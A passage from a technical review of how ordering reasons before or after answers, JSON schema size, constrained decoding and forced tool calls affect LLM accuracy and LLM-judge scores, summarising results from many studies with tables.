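In some cases the reasons-first order did worse. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents and support each label with quotes from the text. The output was JSON with a label field and an explanation field for the list of quotes. They tested both orders on 300 items from each of five datasets.

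| Dataset | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, quotes first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, quotes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Evidence Inference (treatment comparisons) | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

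GPT-4 did better with the label first on four of the five datasets. Elbakian and Carton report significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, and none for Gemini. They conclude overall that order does not matter, which fits Gemini's results better than GPT-4's.

Elbakian and Carton's counts show that the quotes-first scores leave out every output without a valid quote. For GPT-4, this removed 40% of the outputs on Evidence Inference, leaving 179, and 15% on HealthFC. The remaining items may have been easier or harder than those removed, which could have skewed the scores on these two datasets. On the other three datasets, 2% or less of GPT-4's outputs were left out, so the omissions can't explain its losses there.

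The losses could arise because the explanation is a list of quotes rather than a chain of reasoning. In WikiAttack, a harmless comment has no evidence to quote, so the correct explanation is an empty list. A model that starts with the quotes has to decide whether to quote anything before writing anything about the comment as a whole. Once it has quoted a sentence as evidence, "no attack" fits badly with that quote, so writing the explanation first can lock in a decision as writing the answer first would.

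GPT-4's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. In the quotes-first order, about 85% of what it quoted matched the passages that human annotators had marked when it labelled a WikiAttack comment correctly, compared with 18% when it got the label wrong. Elbakian and Carton don't give the same figures for the label-first order, so the explanation is still a guess. It would be easy to test by asking the model for a sentence or two about the whole comment before any quotes.

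### Images and actions

In a more recent experiment, swapping the order had large effects in both directions. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. The instructions stayed the same, and only the order of the answer and the explanation in the JSON changed.

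On everyday questions about photographs, the order changed accuracy by less than two percentage points for either model. On 70 harder questions, Qwen was more accurate when it gave its reasons first (80.0% against 75.7%), and LLaVA was more accurate when it gave its answer first (75.7% against 65.7%). With so few questions, those gaps are only three answers for Qwen and seven for LLaVA.

The next task was to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On about 5,700 contradictions, Qwen's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 with reasons first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA scored higher with the answer first, at 75.6 compared with 62.4. In each of the other two categories, Qwen's scores for the two orders differed by no more than a point.

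On Winoground, a set of deliberately confusing pairs of images and captions, field order changed which image Qwen tended to choose but barely changed its overall accuracy. Each problem gives a caption and asks which of two images it describes. With the answer first, Qwen was right 42.5% of the time when the first image was correct and 82.5% when the second was. With the reasons first, those figures were 71.5% and 55.5%. The averages are 62.5% with the answer first and 63.5% with the reasons first. Testing only captions that belonged to the first image would have shown a gain of 29 points from writing the reasons first.

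Formatting also affected the scores. Before any further training, Qwen more often wrapped the JSON in extra formatting or declined to choose any of the options when it gave reasons first, and the answer-extraction software failed on some of these outputs. Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on explained examples in both orders. This removed most of the formatting errors and most of the gap on contradictions. Qwen scored 87.4 with reasons first and 88.4 with the answer first. On all three labels, both fine-tuned models did slightly better with the answer first, by 1 to 5 points.

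Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, report the same pattern for models that drive cars or control robot arms. Models that chose an action and then explained it consistently outperformed models that reasoned first. Reasoning helped weaker models but could hurt stronger ones. The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because Lin and colleagues trained separate models for the two orders, and training a model to choose actions directly from the image may simply make it better at choosing them. Their results do show that when a model reasons first, mistakes in its reasoning can carry over into its action. When they replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version, its score on navigation decisions fell from 72.1 to 11.8.

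### The car wash question

A model can also give its answer first without a schema, if something in the prompt nudges it to open with its conclusion. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, examined such a case with a single question, in which someone who wants a clean car lives 100 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

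With a ten-line prompt to go through the situation, task, action and result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo then put the same four steps in the prompt of a real product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions. Claude answered "drive" in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames the error on putting the answer first. In one response from a separate manual test, Claude opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and finally recommended driving. Software that read only the opening line would have recorded the wrong answer next to a correct explanation.

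That response is a clear example of lock-in, but it doesn't seem typical. None of the 20 responses in the trials with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be there, so Claude wasn't finding the right reasons after committing too early. The long prompt also differed from the short one in many other ways, such as giving Claude a persona, asking for most answers in 30 to 60 words and adding rules about quoting numbers. The closest thing to an answer-first instruction in the version Jo prints is "Lead with specifics, not generalities". The experiment shows that a reasoning method that works in a short prompt can fail in a long one, and order is one of several plausible reasons.

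### Does the number of steps explain the pattern?

These results would fit together if order matters when an answer takes several steps but hardly matters when it takes one. The large losses from answering first came from arithmetic and logic puzzles, while the effects for error types and painting styles were close to zero. LLaDA's results by difficulty also fit, since it got more than 95% of the three-number sums right with the answer first, which left very little room for written steps to help.

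Qwen loses the most accuracy by answering first, so a breakdown of its results by difficulty would be more informative, but Yu and colleagues don't give one. Its overall scores allow a rough estimate. The three-number sums make up 24% of ReasonOrderQA, and Qwen got 29.4% of the whole set right when it answered first. If it got nearly all of those sums right, as LLaDA did, it must have failed more than 90% of the harder problems. When it gave its reasons first, it got 91.8% of the whole set right, so it must have solved most of the harder problems.

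Counting steps isn't quite enough, however. In the notation of the first section, where x is everything the model has read and r is a rationale, the gain from putting the reasons first is

gain = Σ p(r|x) · p(correct|x,r) − p(correct|x).

The sum is the model's accuracy when it writes a rationale first, averaged over the rationales it might write. The last term is its accuracy when it answers directly. For an easy arithmetic problem, the last term is already close to 1, so there is little to gain. For Aleksiev's two-step task, both terms are close to zero, so writing the rationale first had little effect even though the task has more steps. The gain is largest on problems of intermediate difficulty, which the model can solve by writing out the steps but not by answering directly.

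The formula also allows for rationales that don't help. In *FEANEL*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the error type correctly in 64.6% of elementary cases without its thinking mode and in 71.4% with it, using the short prompt. For secondary essays, its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.7%. So reasoning beforehand can help even with this apparently simple label. Yet putting the explanation first barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on the same task. The models are different, but so is the text they write before the label. In thinking mode, a model can consider several error types and reject some of them. The explanation field is for a short note telling a pupil what the mistake was, and a model that starts writing such a note has more or less decided already.

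The same distinction may explain why GPT-4 lost accuracy when it began with quotes. A field called "explanation" or "evidence" can come first without containing any of the steps that lead to the answer, whereas the reasoning field in the maths experiments contained the calculation.

Liang and colleagues' result on contradictions is the hardest to fit into the pattern. Choosing one of three labels for a picture and a sentence looks like a one-step task, but changing the order moved Qwen's score by 27 points and LLaVA's by 13 in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning almost closed Qwen's gap, so the original difference probably reflects habits the model had before fine-tuning, such as a tendency to avoid answering "contradiction" straight away, more than a need for written steps. The direction of the effect is therefore hard to predict from the task alone when a model hasn't been trained on that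 task.

### Few tests on current models

None of these order swaps used a current frontier model. The most capable models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even Liang and colleagues' September 2026 study used two open models with about 7 billion parameters. Jo's work on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more recent than most, but it changed the whole prompt, and Jo's temperature setting also switched off the model's extended thinking.

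The experiments that swap field order also leave out reasoning models. Ye and colleagues ran several of them on their benchmark but compared the two orders only on GPT-4o. Because reasoning models reason before they start writing the JSON, the large losses seen in Qwen2.5-7B should mostly disappear in them. A small experiment could test this prediction, since Castillo's comparison seems to have needed only about 300 answers.

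## Is it enough to put a reasoning field inside the schema?

With a capable model and a short schema, a reasoning field placed before the answer usually gives about the same accuracy as free text. Small models often lose accuracy even when the reasoning comes first, and a long schema can make the loss much larger. This loss, called the format cost, is separate from the effect of field order.

Let F be a model's accuracy when it reasons in free text, R its accuracy in JSON with the reasoning first, and A its accuracy in JSON with the answer first. Then

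F − A = (F − R) + (R − A).

The first bracket is the loss due to the format, and the second is the effect of field order, which the swaps in the previous section measured. Comparing free text with answer-first JSON measures the sum of the two, so a loss caused by the order may be mistaken for one caused by the format.

### The dispute of 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded that format restrictions make models reason worse. In one task, Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". The models answered in plain text, in JSON that the prompt described, or in the API's JSON mode.

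| Model | Plain text | JSON described in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" key before the "reason" key in every response, so the large drop in the last column may not be an effect of the format itself. Tam and colleagues note that JSON mode failed to keep the reasoning first on reasoning tasks, but they don't say why. "Answer" precedes "reason" alphabetically, so a sorting step could have caused it.

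The middle column comes closer to measuring the effect of format alone, since those prompts asked for the reasoning first. Gemini's score rises there, while the other two models' scores fall sharply. GPT-3.5's 25.2% is an average over nine wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so its score depended heavily on the wording. Broken output also explains some of the losses elsewhere in the study. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% on GSM8K in plain text to 23.4% in JSON, but 60% of its JSON outputs failed to parse.

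In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has a stake in the answer. In the recorded data, Kurt found that the JSON-mode prompt for Llama included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields. Kurt's new prompt showed a reasoning field followed by an answer field, with one solved example. With this prompt, Llama-3-8B got 73% right on Last Letter in JSON without enforcement and 77% with it. It also scored higher with enforcement on GSM8K (78% against 77%) and on a task about tracking shuffled objects (44% against 41%).

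These gains are small, since Last Letter has 150 test questions and a four-point difference is six answers. Kurt's rerun shows that Llama could do the task in JSON once it had been told the fields and could reason before answering. It doesn't show that JSON beats plain text, because Kurt's plain-text runs, in which Llama scored 66% to 68%, used a different prompt. Kurt objects to the same mismatch in the original paper.

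The scoring method also made the results harder to interpret. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to extract the answers, which gave an accuracy of 57% on one set of plain-text outputs. When Kurt rescored the same recorded outputs, accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern and 61% with a looser set of patterns.

A result in the original paper also supports Kurt. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K with OpenAI's schema-enforcing API and 94.6% in plain text. The corresponding scores were 81.8% and 82.9% on shuffled objects, and 86.1% and 83.1% on Last Letter. JSON often helped on labelling tasks. Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 diseases rose from 41.6% in plain text to 84.9% in JSON mode, perhaps because the format kept it to the permitted answers.

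### Does the cost come from masking or from the request?

A developer who asks for JSON changes both the prompt and the set of tokens the model may write. Both sides argued about the second change, constrained decoding, but later studies examined the two changes separately.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the model has already written its rationale r, and the schema permits the correct answer y. Masking changes the probability of that answer to

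q(y|x,r) = p(y|x,r) / Z,

where Z is now the product, over the tokens of the answer, of the probability the model gave to all permitted tokens. Z is at most 1, so the correct answer becomes more likely or stays the same.

The proof holds the rationale fixed, so it applies to an answer field that follows the reasoning and does not justify putting the verdict first. In the moderation example from the first section, masking prevented the model from discussing the case before giving its verdict. In the proof, such a discussion counts as a wrong answer, even though it might have led to the right one.

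Their experiments on open models agree with the proof. With the same prompt and expected format, masking matched or improved accuracy. Enforcing the format alone greatly improved accuracy when a model often broke the format. On Last Letter, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 23.1% to 86.7% when the model reasoned inside JSON. Ruling out impossible answers gave more consistent gains across models. When Llama-3-8B reasoned freely on Last Letter and then wrote its answer as JSON, requiring exactly four letters raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, the model had correctly listed o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the four-letter rule made it add the missing letter.

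Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that most of the loss from structured output comes from asking for the format in the prompt. They tested six open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats all put reasoning before the answer, so field order can't explain the losses. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically clear loss, and in 36 of those the loss appeared with the prompt alone, before masking was used to block invalid tokens. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and masking lowered them by another 1.6.

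Masking did hurt on the maths problems, where JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 9 points without masking and 16 with it. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the mask was active while the model wrote its reasoning and could have changed that reasoning.

### A reasoning field may hold too little reasoning

Models probably lose accuracy inside a schema partly because they write less there. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often, more than 40% of the time, where the format had shortened or lengthened the output most. This correlation doesn't show that the change in length caused the errors, since length may also vary most on hard questions.

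Nguyen and colleagues compared a reasoning field inside JSON with free reasoning followed by JSON in the same response. They enforced the format and the four-letter answer in both. The results for Last Letter show how much the models differ:

| Model | Reasoning field inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
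| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens when it reasoned inside JSON and 157 when it reasoned freely. The larger Qwen models lost at most a few points inside JSON, but the gap for Qwen3.5-9B widened to 8 points with eight names instead of four.

Llama's 2% and Kurt's 77% are for the same task, and both prompts put a reasoning field first. The most likely explanation for the gap is Kurt's solved example, whose reasoning field went through the names one by one. The other prompt had no example and asked only for step-by-step thinking in a field called "reason". A model can fill that field with a plan to take the last letter of each word and join them, without working out a single letter. Nguyen and colleagues print one output with a "reason" field like this, although in that case the model had already worked out the letters above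 the JSON. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so nobody has confirmed this explanation.

A schema can also improve the reasoning. On logic puzzles, the open model Nemotron3-nano tended to start its free-text answers by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. The JSON reasoning field made it go through the clues in order, and its accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points. Lee and colleagues attribute its free-text errors to premature commitment, so free text alone does not prevent lock-in.

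### The size of the schema

*Capacity, Not Format*, by Hengxin Fan, gives the clearest evidence that a reasoning field can do little harm to a model's performance while a large schema does a lot. Fan tested four schemas on 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH dataset. The smallest had only an answer field, the next added a single reasoning field before it, and the third had fields for an approach and a list of steps. The largest took 1,774 characters to describe. It required a restatement of the problem, every known and unknown value with its unit, a strategy with possible pitfalls, a check on every step and an alternative method, all before the final answer.

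| Model | Free text | Answer only | Reasoning, answer | Approach, steps, answer | Largest schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Every model did about as well with one reasoning field as in free text, but GPT-4o fell to 17% without that field. Fan doesn't explain why the other three models did so well with an answer field alone. The prompt told them to write only the JSON, but nothing enforced this, so they may have written out their reasoning anyway.

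In the main experiment, with the largest schema, Sonnet scored 88.7%, compared with 89.3% in free text. Haiku fell 36.2 points, from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini fell 28.0 points, from 62.3% to 34.3%. To check whether the long instructions caused these losses, Fan asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Haiku then scored 80.7% and GPT-4o-mini 53.7%, so the length and detail of the instructions account for about 8 or 9 points of each loss.

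Most of Haiku's remaining loss came from the 2,048-token limit. Haiku hit it in 49% of its JSON responses, and nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, within 5 points of its free-text score. GPT-4o-mini never hit the 2,048-token limit, and raising the limit barely helped. Fan attributes GPT-4o-mini's loss to reasoning and formatting competing for the model's limited capacity. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments didn't test it by measuring anything inside the model.

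The result for Sonnet is less certain than it looks. When Fan later reran the largest schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan suspects that Anthropic changed how it served the model. But a change that hurt only the largest schema would still mean that the format reduced performance for anyone using the API at the time.

Schema size also explains an apparent conflict in the results for Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues found that JSON didn't lower its scores on any of their three benchmarks, but their schema had just two fields, and Haiku's scores didn't drop in Fan's two-field version either. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano also did about as well in JSON as in free text. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's maths score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders about proceeding to solve the problem.

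Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, report that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. Their templates also contained only reasoning and an answer. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each tested at the 5% and 10% significance levels. Two comparisons showed an effect at 5% and three at 10%, about as many as chance alone would produce.

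That doesn't rule out moderate effects. GPT-4o already scored 94% or more on three of the eight tasks, which left little room for the format to help. On questions about running computer systems, it scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, but even this difference was not statistically clear. The smaller models that Yuan and colleagues tested were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

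### Forced tool calls

A forced tool call can remove the reasoning altogether. Fan compared several ways of getting a structured answer from GPT-4o-mini on the same hard maths problems:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Free text | 60% |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% |
| Largest schema, described in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced tool call | 10% |

When the API forced a call, the model wrote the function's arguments with no text before them. Fan doesn't list the function's parameters, so we can't tell from this result whether a reasoning parameter at the start would have helped.

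Letting the models reason before the tool call restored their accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when it reasoned in one turn and submitted its answer through the tool in the next. Claude Haiku 4.5, which can write text before a call in the same response, scored 88%. Making the tool optional was less dependable. GPT-4o-mini got 57% right but called the tool on only 8 of the 100 problems, which makes this option little use for software that requires a call.

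### Reasoning first and formatting later

The same remedy works for ordinary structured replies. The model can solve the problem in free text and then write the JSON, either in the same response or in a second call. When Lee and colleagues used a second call, accuracy clearly improved in 42 of 72 comparisons and clearly worsened in 2. However, the second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay. The single-response method of Nguyen and colleagues, which starts masking only after the free reasoning ends, added fewer than 15 tokens to the free-text output.

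Fan used one prompt with a thinking phase followed by a formatting phase. Compared with the largest schema, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering about 80% and 87% of what they had lost relative to free text. Delaying the formatting may not explain the whole gain, because the JSON in the formatting phase also had three main fields instead of seven. In a separate test of schema sizes, the two-field schema did at least as well without a thinking phase, with 90.3% for Haiku and 58.3% for GPT-4o-mini. A developer who can shorten the schema may therefore not need a separate reasoning phase.

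Formatting a free-text answer afterwards can introduce new errors. Tam and colleagues tried this two-step method in 2024 and found that its results usually matched those of plain text, but that Llama-3-8B sometimes made mistakes in the conversion. For a moderation system, it's worth checking that the label in the JSON matches the conclusion of the free text.

### Labels and reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from maths and puzzles. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, by Sin-Ying Lin, tested a labelling task closer to moderation. The model labelled short workplace messages by how their arguments were built, for example a conclusion followed by a reason ("We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load."). The four labels were invented words such as "tomil" and "varek", so the model had to apply the definitions in the schema and couldn't guess from the names.

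Lin then added a required reasoning field before the label:

| Model | Label only | Reasoning field, then label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 80.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 81.7% | 99.2% |

The gains are large, but the test had only 48 messages, which each model labelled five times. Sonnet's gain with reasoning on amounts to about eight messages. Lin never placed the reasoning field after the label. In a model that writes from left to right, a later field could affect the label only through its name and description in the schema. Position therefore probably matters, but confirming this would require a test that swaps the order.

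Sonnet's own reasoning mode made no difference on this task until the schema also included a reasoning field. Lin doesn't report how much Sonnet wrote in that mode, and it may have reasoned only briefly because the messages seemed easy. GPT-5.4, by contrast, rose from 80% to 100% with its reasoning on and no reasoning field. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 98% and 100% with the label field alone, whether their reasoning was on or off.

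Other studies also suggest that reasoning models lose little performance to the format. Yuan and colleagues found OpenAI's o3 consistently resistant to format effects. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the open models lost almost nothing on average when they reasoned before writing the structured output. Turning reasoning on clearly improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons but worsened them in 11, mostly on logic puzzles, so it was less reliable than a second call. Fan found that the largest schema lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition maths by 5.3 points without extended thinking and 2.3 with it, though neither drop was statistically clear.

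### Which arrangement to use

A reasoning field inside the schema is enough when the schema is short, the model is a recent commercial one or a larger open one, and the task needs only a label or a few steps. The moderation schema with a rationale and a verdict meets these conditions. The field should ask for the reasoning that leads to the verdict, and a solved example in the prompt can demonstrate this. The token limit also has to leave room for the whole object, or the output may end before the verdict.

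Letting the model reason in free text before it fills in the schema is safer for small open models on problems with several steps, for long schemas that can't be shortened, and for any API setting that forces a tool call. If the model can write text before the JSON, the reasoning and the JSON can go in one response. Otherwise, a second call is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences.

A reasoning model with reasoning turned on often needs neither, but Sonnet's result on Lin's task shows that this setting is not always enough. A developer can run the same labelled cases with and without the reasoning field, and keep the field if it helps.

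## How do an LLM judge's scores change when the reasons come first?

Putting the reasons first can change an LLM judge's scores a lot. In the most direct experiment, one version of GPT-4 rated the same flawed dialogues about two points worse on a 10-point scale when it gave its reasons before the score. Whether the new scores are better is much less clear. Studies that compared judges with human raters found either modest gains from putting the reasons first or no reliable difference. A later study found that writing reasons can discard useful information about how close a decision was.

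### Harsher scores for the same dialogues

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) asked four OpenAI models to rate sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The researchers grouped dialogues that language models had written for an earlier project into 25 sets of four to six. Each set had at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction between two conversations.

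They wrote six output instructions. The JSON contained a score alone, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a score, and the prompt either showed an example of the output or described its fields. Each model rated every set ten times under each instruction. These are some of the average scores, with the models' release dates as OpenAI writes them (0613 is 13 June 2023):

| Model and instruction | Score only | Score first | Reasons first |
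|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-0613, fields described | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5-1106, example shown | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4-0613, fields described | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4-1106, fields described | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4-1106, example shown | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |

GPT-4-0613's average score rose by 2.08 points when the reasons came first, about 1.8 times the standard deviation of its scores. If a system flagged every set that scored 5 or more, it would flag the average set only when the reasons came first. Scores from GPT-4-1106, released five months later, hardly changed. They were already high when the score came first, so they had less room to rise.

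The first two columns also differ. Asking for reasons after the score raised GPT-4-1106's average by 0.95 points when the prompt described the fields and lowered it by 0.63 when the prompt showed an example. In both columns, the model has written no reasons when it gives the score, so these changes must come from the wording of the request, which affected this model's scores more than the order did.

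Chen and colleagues suggest that giving reasons first helps a judge follow its instructions. Their prompt contained five special rules, including one to put the number of issues ahead of their impact and another to give extra weight to aspects with significant issues instead of averaging. Both rules raise the score when a dialogue has many flaws, and they are easier to apply once the judge has written the flaws down. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules, most scores fell and the gaps between instructions narrowed. They tested this on only one dialogue set, with 50 runs per instruction, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

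The wording of the reasons field might also have made the judges harsher. In the version of the prompt that described the fields, the instruction was to "point out the issues", and a bad score follows naturally from a list of faults. The wording can't explain the whole effect, because the example version used a neutral request for reasons and GPT-3.5-1106's score still rose by more than two points.

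Chen and colleagues chose not to collect human ratings because they regard the task as subjective. In their abstract, they describe reasons-first evaluations as more comprehensive, but their experiment can't show that 5.34 is a better score than 3.26. Every set contained real problems, which makes 3.26 look lenient, but nobody had established how severe the problems were. Chen and colleagues also describe GPT-4-0613's reasons as similar in the two orders, so a person who read only the reasons might not have noticed that one order produced harsher scores.

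Chu, Chen and Nakayama reported the same sensitivity to order in their follow-up, *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (2024). They added that optimizing the prompt may improve the scores' alignment if enough data is available. The two papers share much of their text, so the follow-up is not an independent replication.

### Do the new scores agree better with people?

In 2023, a popular way to compare two chatbots was to show GPT-4 both answers and ask for two scores on the first line, followed by an explanation. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, which compared LLM judges with people, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an explanation written after the scores could not support them. They rewrote the template so that the judge gave its "evaluation evidence" before the scores.

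To test the evidence-first order, three of the researchers judged pairs of answers to 80 questions and took their majority view (a win, a loss or a tie) as the correct result. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 52.7% of the time with the scores first and 56.5% with the evidence first. ChatGPT rose from 44.4% to 52.6%. Those gains amount to about three and seven questions, respectively. The new template also asked for each score on its own labelled line, so order was not the only change. ChatGPT gained more, but it started from a very low level. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.06 to 0.23.

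Other changes helped about as much. Sampling six explanations and averaging the scores raised GPT-4 to 60.9%. Swapping the order of the answers for three of the six samples raised it to 62.5% for the same cost. Individual annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, but that figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

Chiang and Lee (2023) ran a cleaner comparison in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT rate news summaries and chat replies on four qualities each, and averaged 20 sampled ratings in each case. They then measured how well these ratings correlated with human ratings using Pearson's r, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

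| Quality | Score only | Score, then explanation | Analysis, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary coherence | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summary consistency | 0.328 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summary fluency | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summary relevance | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Reply naturalness | 0.408 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Reply coherence | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Reply engagingness | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
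| Reply groundedness | 0.358 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

The average correlation rises from 0.39 with a score alone to 0.52 with an explanation after the score, and to 0.56 with the analysis first. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking for an explanation at all, even one written too late to affect the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating gives one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones. A simpler possibility is that the "score only" instruction was a bad prompt. When Chiang and Lee dropped it and asked only how good the sample was, ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number, but the number usually matched human ratings better.

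Analysis-first has the higher correlation in seven of the eight rows, yet Chiang and Lee concluded that neither order was significantly better. A second measure, Kendall's tau, supports them. It compares only how the judge and the humans rank the samples, and for the summaries it averages 0.36 in both orders. (For the chat replies, the published values are identical to three decimals in the two orders, which looks like a copying error.)

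These results are compatible with the large shift that Chen and colleagues found, because adding two points to every score changes neither correlation. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, a November 2026 paper, reports that changing the format of the score likewise shifted the level of the ratings, while the rankings remained highly correlated. A team with a fixed pass mark should therefore reset it after changing the field order.

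### Judges without reasons contradict themselves more

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges for consistency with themselves rather than against human raters, who disagree with each other. For each of 650 questions with six answers, every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The first measure is the share of pairs where the two verdicts conflict. The second is the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. For example, no ranking fits the verdicts of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

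The judges normally gave their reasons before their verdict. When Feng and colleagues told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent. When all six answers came from the same model, and were therefore close in quality, the effect varied by judge. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's consistency stayed the same or improved.

This is the best recent evidence for letting a judge reason first, but it compares reasoning first with giving no reasons at all. A schema that asks for the score first and an explanation afterwards could perform somewhere in between, because asking for an explanation can itself improve the score, as it did in Chiang and Lee's experiment.

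Across 13 models, the more consistent judges also tended to make fewer errors on a set with known answers (the rank correlation between inconsistency and error rate was 0.89). Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself. Even with explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of the easier pairs and 25% of the closer ones. The figures for human judges were 15% and 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures include disagreement between people.

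Feng and colleagues also had the judge write a list of criteria once for each question, before giving any verdicts, and apply it to all 15 pairs of answers. Conflicts between swapped pairs fell by 16%, and the number of verdicts that broke the ranking fell by 11%. They infer that judges otherwise change their criteria depending on which two answers they are comparing. A free-form rationale doesn't prevent this, because the judge writes a new one for each comparison.

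### What a single score leaves out

The case against reasons-first starts from the fact that a judge produces more than one number. Before it writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Suppose two answers get these probabilities:

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 6.6 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 5.8 |

If the system takes the most likely score, both answers get 6 and tie. If it multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results, A scores 0.8 higher.

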